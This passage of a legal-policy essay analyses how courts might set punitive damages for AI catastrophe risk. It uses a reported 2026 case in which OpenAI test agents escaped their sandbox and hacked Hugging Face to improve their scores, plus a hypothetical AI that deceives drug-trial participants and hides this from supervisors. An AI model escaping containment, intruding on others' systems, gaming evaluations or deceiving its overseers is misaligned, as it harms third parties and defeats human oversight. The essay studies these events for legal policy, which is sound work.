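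Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests raising the payments or ignoring each developer's own answers when setting its fee. He would also have independent experts make up the vast majority of the group and fine anyone who colluded. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Honest answers could still be inaccurate, because the method rewards answers that are more common than the group expected and never checks the estimates against actual disasters.

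Weil's argument against taxing AI applies to part of this plan. He supports carbon taxes because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage and is easy to measure. But two AI systems of the same size may carry very different risks if one developer has done much more to make its system safe. If regulators could measure the risk accurately before release, he argues, they could simply decide whether to allow the system. He prefers to wait until a system has failed, when courts will know more about it.

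Trout makes a similar criticism of American nuclear indemnity fees, which regulators calculated by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by fixed rates. Operators could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. His own program could repeat that mistake, because he recommends basing the fee on computing power and gives a sample survey question about the risk from "an AI trained on compute x". He does mention individual fees for developers, which the program would need in order to reward careful developers.

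The two proposals could work together if courts or legislators reduced a developer's punitive damages by the fees it had already paid. Otherwise, the developer would pay twice for the same uninsurable risk. Both proposals would also fund safety work, Weil's by sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund and Trout's by using the fees to match what developers spend on shared safety research.

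Trout notes that a government insurer would also be judgment-proof in an existential disaster, meaning it could not pay for the losses. His fee could still make a developer more careful, because the developer pays it before anything goes wrong, but the government's promise to cover those losses would be worthless.

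## Could an expected AI catastrophe enter the ratio? A worked case

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for data that would improve their test scores. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

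The known damage was fairly limited. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. The agents also obtained credentials and some private data and broke into OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

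OpenAI called the event a "warning shot". METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated independently, and one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence, as a personal view, that it "might be the last one we get". In November, the California Attorney General's Office argued in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that anything relying on a computer system or an internet connection "could be at risk in a future loss-of-control event". The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sees a danger to critical infrastructure, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

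Nobody seems to have sued for punitive damages over the intrusion. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued in September for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers, not for damages. California wants injunctions, the return of money, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Hugging Face has the most obvious claim for damages, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead, Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. This section therefore uses an invented case to show how a court might calculate the ratio.

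### Six denominators for one award

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into the systems of an accounting firm worth $50 million. While searching for files to help with its task, it corrupts client records. An employee who happens to be working late notices and disconnects the servers. Repairs cost $400,000. If the employee had gone home, the intrusion would probably have cost the firm $5 million by morning.

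The firm sues. Its expert persuades the jury that the event revealed a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the equivalent of a million deaths at $10 million each. The expected harm is $10 trillion ÷ 100,000, or $100 million. The jury awards the firm $400,000 in compensatory damages and $100 million in punitive damages.

| Harm counted | Amount | Ratio for $100 million | Largest award at 9 to 1 |
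|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's actual harm | $400,000 | 250 to 1 | $3.6 million |
| What the same intrusion would probably have cost the firm | $5 million | 20 to 1 | $45 million |
| The firm's total loss in a catastrophe, undiscounted | $50 million | 2 to 1 | $450 million |
| That loss discounted to $500, plus actual harm | $400,500 | about 250 to 1 | $3.6 million |
| Everyone's expected harm | $100 million | 1 to 1 | $900 million |
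| Everyone's undiscounted harm | $10 trillion | 0.00001 to 1 | $90 trillion |

The fourth row barely differs from the first because the firm would suffer so little of the total loss. Its $50 million loss is 1/200,000 of the $10 trillion total, so its share of the $100 million in expected harm is $500. It would take 200,000 firms of the same size suing together for their own expected losses to equal the jury's award.

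### Everyone's loss and the firm's own

*Williams* rules out the last two rows, because nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be nonparties. It also undermines the jury's $100 million figure, because adding up the expected losses of everyone the developer endangered amounts to punishing the developer directly for the danger to nonparties. Even if a judge later found a denominator that made the ratio look modest, the developer could still ask for a new trial because of how the jury calculated the sum.

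The firm has one good reply. In *Campbell*, Justice Kennedy refused to count harm to State Farm's other customers partly because they could sue for themselves. The victims of a $10 trillion catastrophe could also sue, but they could never collect most of their losses. If courts leave those losses out of the small case too, the developer will never pay for them. This policy argument is persuasive, and it is why Weil made his proposal.

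But Justice Breyer's concerns in *Williams* about speculation and absent victims are even stronger when the harm at issue is a million deaths that never happened. Even a trial judge convinced by Weil's argument could not act on it unless the U.S. Supreme Court allowed it.

A government lawsuit largely avoids the nonparty problem. California sued OpenAI on behalf of the people of the state, so the case is about the danger to the public. International Business Times UK reports that the state claims unsafe testing is a public nuisance because the damage it could do outweighs any benefit to society. A judge who agrees can order safer testing without putting a price on a catastrophe. But the financial penalty the state is asking for, $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, does not depend on how much harm the violation risked.

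The firm's best remaining argument for counting the catastrophe rests on its own total loss of $50 million. That figure excludes harm to nonparties and, like the royalties in *TXO*, isn't discounted for probability. It gives a ratio of 2 to 1, which would normally cause no trouble. But it is right only if the catastrophe would wipe out the firm, which is doubtful. Most of the world's accounting firms would survive a disaster that killed a million people. If one in ten went out of business, the average loss for a firm of this size would be $5 million, and the ratio would rise to 20 to 1.

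The $50 million figure also does not explain the award, because the jury never asked what the firm would have lost in a catastrophe. Justice O'Connor objected in *TXO* to defending a verdict with a calculation the jury had not made, and the California Supreme Court later took a similar position in *Simon*.

If the court discounts the firm's loss for probability, it gets $500, which is too little to help the firm. The plaintiff would have to be worth a little over $1 trillion for its discounted loss to bring the ratio down to 9 to 1. Only a few of the world's largest companies could then make a developer pay for a danger that everyone shared. Such a rule is hard to justify, but it follows from combining expected harm with the limit on nonparty harm.

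### How likely the harm has to be

The $5 million in the second row is much easier to defend. It would have been the firm's own loss, from the same intrusion, and it was probable. It should satisfy both a court that insists on harm "likely to result" and the "reasonable likelihood" test from the Ferrari case. A security specialist could estimate how fast the damage was spreading, and an accountant could value the lost records and the customers who would have left.

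Counting $5 million still leaves a ratio of 20 to 1. If the court applied a limit of 9 to 1, the firm would keep $45 million and lose more than half the award. A court that discounted for probability would allow less. If the firm had a 60 percent chance of losing the full $5 million and would otherwise have lost $400,000, the expected harm was 0.6 × $5 million + 0.4 × $400,000, or $3.16 million. A 9 to 1 limit would then allow about $28 million.

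The developer may object that it deserves credit if the damage stayed small. In the invented case the developer deserves none, because the firm's own employee stopped the agent. The real case is less clear. California alleges in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, Hugging Face alerted the company to the attack. OpenAI says in its published account that its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and that OpenAI then worked out the connection and notified Hugging Face. In either version, the agents had already finished their main attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not claim much credit for limiting the damage.

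A 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe is not "likely" in any ordinary sense. The firm could answer that Justice Stevens never asked how likely TXO was to succeed, and that judges in Georgia and Missouri counted the risk of a deadly road accident without asking how probable one was. It could add that a very large harm deserves attention even when improbable. Most people would want a developer to take precautions against a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths.

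That is a good reason to take precautions, but not to count the full loss. TXO wanted the whole royalty, so the chance that it would fail did not make its attempt much less blameworthy. Nobody at the developer wanted a catastrophe. If the court counts the undiscounted $50 million, the denominator is 100,000 times the firm's expected loss, and that denominator would be the same even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

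The firm might also point out that the developer runs many tests. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the invented developer had 80 such failures, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be about 1 in 1,250. But the firm's share of the expected loss would rise only from $500 to $40,000, and the ratio would still be about 227 to 1. The developer would object that 79 of those failures did not involve this firm.

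Another difficulty is that the catastrophe may differ in kind from the plaintiff's injury. In an example from Weil, an AI system running a trial of a risky new drug deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 in harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $2 billion. Weil would award each injured participant $20 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 200 to 1.

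No drug trial of 100 people could cause $1 trillion in harm. Weil argues that a system capable of this deception might have hidden its faults until it could do far more damage elsewhere. A defence lawyer would call this a different wrong, and Kennedy wrote in *Campbell* that courts may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for unrelated acts unlike the one that hurt the plaintiff. Weil could answer that a single act, the decision to use an untrustworthy system, created both dangers. This answer is strongest when the same defect could have caused both harms.

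The accounting firm is in a somewhat better position than the drug trial participants. An agent that breaks into one company might go on to break into thousands, so the firm's expert could describe the catastrophe as the same intrusion continuing to spread. But if the expert relies on what a more capable system might do next year, the court should not count that harm as potential harm from this intrusion.

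### A failed scheme or a shot into a crowd

The developer planned to test its agent without hurting anyone, so *TXO*'s test, taken literally, gives a potential harm of zero, as it does for the contractor with the defective boiler.

The firm might try to use the agent's plan instead. Lotz (2026) notes in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a California law bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. But a developer can be liable for what its agent did without sharing the agent's goal, much as an employer can be liable for an employee's careless driving without wanting a crash.

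Attributing the agent's goal to the developer would not help much anyway, because the agent in the invented case was trying to get files, and getting them would have cost the firm $5 million at most. The real agents also had a narrow aim. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical review and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the answers and continued on the mistaken assumption that the answers alone would not earn them a pass. Their scheme looks reckless and rather pointless, but it was not an attempt to cause a catastrophe.

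The man who fires into a crowd is a closer comparison, because he may not want to hit anyone either. He is so blameworthy because he knows the crowd is there. OpenAI had some warning too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. It had also deliberately reduced the safeguards on the models it was testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

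OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It runs these tests to find out what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release, whereas shooting into a crowd has no useful purpose. OpenAI says that a team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand how serious the problem was. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. That argument is of limited help to OpenAI, because the company cannot easily claim to have been surprised by a danger the whole industry had identified.

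A better comparison might be the owner of a shooting range who believes the back wall is solid, although one of his staff has seen holes in it. He is clearly careless, and perhaps reckless if the staff member told him. In California, a company normally owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault, so the firm would have to prove who knew what. The New York non-profit alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the intrusion knowingly or "in willful blindness", but no court has tested the allegation.

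If the firm could prove recklessness, *Williams* would let the jury consider the danger to everyone under the first guidepost. The firm's expert could then describe the catastrophe to show how badly the developer had behaved. That testimony might persuade a court to accept a higher ratio to actual harm, but not 250 to 1. Even the 27 to 1 ratio that Missouri's judges allowed for an unsafe truck would support only $10.8 million in punitive damages here.

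The third guidepost, the comparison with civil penalties, would also hurt the firm's case. If the developer faced the $2,500 penalty that California seeks from each OpenAI defendant, $100 million would be 40,000 times the penalty for one violation. In *Gore*, the award the justices struck down was only 1,000 times the maximum penalty. The firm could argue that each corrupted record was a separate violation, or that the legislature had ordinary business fraud in mind when it set the figure. The second argument is probably right, but it also suggests that the developer had little warning of a $100 million punishment.

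### Proving a 1 in 100,000 chance

Even a court that wanted to use expected harm would need a probability. A federal judge may admit expert testimony only if the expert has applied reliable methods to sufficient facts, and it is not obvious that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe that way.

Counting past incidents is the simplest method, but there have been far too few. None of OpenAI's losses of control caused a catastrophe. Suppose there were exactly 80, all independent and equally dangerous. If each has a chance p of becoming a catastrophe, the chance that n incidents cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit for p of roughly 3 ÷ n. For 80 incidents, the limit is about 3.7 percent.

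A record of 80 incidents without a catastrophe is therefore compatible with a chance of 1 in 30, 1 in 100,000 or zero. To show from the record alone that the chance was below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 incidents without a catastrophe, and it would struggle to persuade a jury that it was careful if it had lost control of its agents that often.

Insurers also lack enough claims data on events as rare as an AI catastrophe, so Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects them to model its causes, as nuclear insurers do for reactor accidents. An expert witness could do something similar by breaking the catastrophe into steps. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that an intrusion spreads to many companies before anyone notices, then a 1 in 100 chance that nobody can stop it, and then a 1 in 100 chance that it causes damage on the scale of $10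 trillion. Multiplying the three gives 1 in 100,000.

Records of real incidents provide some evidence for the first step, but the expert would have to rely mostly on judgement for the other two. An expert could easily be wrong by a factor of three at each step, which could make the jury's $100 million 27 times too small or too large. If all three figures are three times too low, the real chance is about 1 in 3,700 and the expected harm is $2.7 billion. If all three are three times too high, the chance is 1 in 2.7 million and the expected harm is $3.7 million.

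Experts disagree much more widely than that about AI risk in general. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of AI going very badly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued the same year that probability estimates of AI catastrophe have no meaningful foundation.

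Amodei's estimate covers everything that might go wrong with AI, so it is of little use for estimating the risk from one agent in one firm's computers. Experts also disagree about what the Hugging Face intrusion showed. According to Jacobs, Delangue called it the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, while some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test environment. If those researchers are right, the intrusion is better evidence of how OpenAI configured its tests than of the chance of a catastrophe. Both explanations may be right, since a setup mistake does not explain why the agents went on to attack another company.

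The jury would also have to combine conflicting estimates. Suppose the firm's expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, and the developer's expert puts it at 1 in 10 million, which makes it $1 million. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 2,000, which gives an expected harm of about $5 billion. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 1 in 100,000, which gives $100 million.

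The ordinary average is right if the jurors think each expert has an even chance of being correct. But it depends almost entirely on the more pessimistic expert's estimate. If the firm had found a witness who said 1 in 100, the ordinary average would have risen tenfold, to about $50 billion. The geometric mean gives each side's expert equal influence, but it does not measure the loss the jurors should expect. The jurors cannot choose between the two averages by applying the normal civil standard, that a fact must be more likely than not.

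Weil admits that estimating the risk is a formidable challenge, but he points out that every policy for reducing AI risk has to do it, at least implicitly. A regulator who requires an expensive safety test, for example, must believe that the danger justifies the cost. A jury would have the advantage of knowing how the system had failed. But it would have to turn its belief about the danger into a sum that one company must pay one plaintiff, while a regulator can often act on a rough belief that the danger is serious.

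The developer would usually have the best evidence. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri described the company's efforts as "extensive and transparent", and OpenAI did publish a technical report and allow an independent investigation. A plaintiff could demand internal records through the court, including any estimates of catastrophic risk, which might be the most credible available. But a developer that expected its estimates to appear in court would have a reason not to write them down.

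Insurance premiums could provide another estimate, made by insurers who would lose money if they guessed too low. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) suggests that insurance markets can adjust the cost of a risk as they learn how likely and how severe it is. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the idea. But he notes in an earlier paper that insurers charge extra when they are uncertain, so a premium reflects more than probability. In that paper he also proposes a cap on developers' liability and doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make them more careful. Premiums for cover up to $200 billion would reveal little about the other 98 percent of a $10 trillion loss.

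A legislature could ask juries an easier question. In the same paper, Trout proposes strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", which he defines as events that caused or "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. The criteria might include particular technical failures or damage to critical infrastructure. A jury could probably decide whether an intrusion met such a definition without choosing between odds of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. But that decision would only establish the developer's liability, and a court would still need another way to decide whether $100 million was too much.
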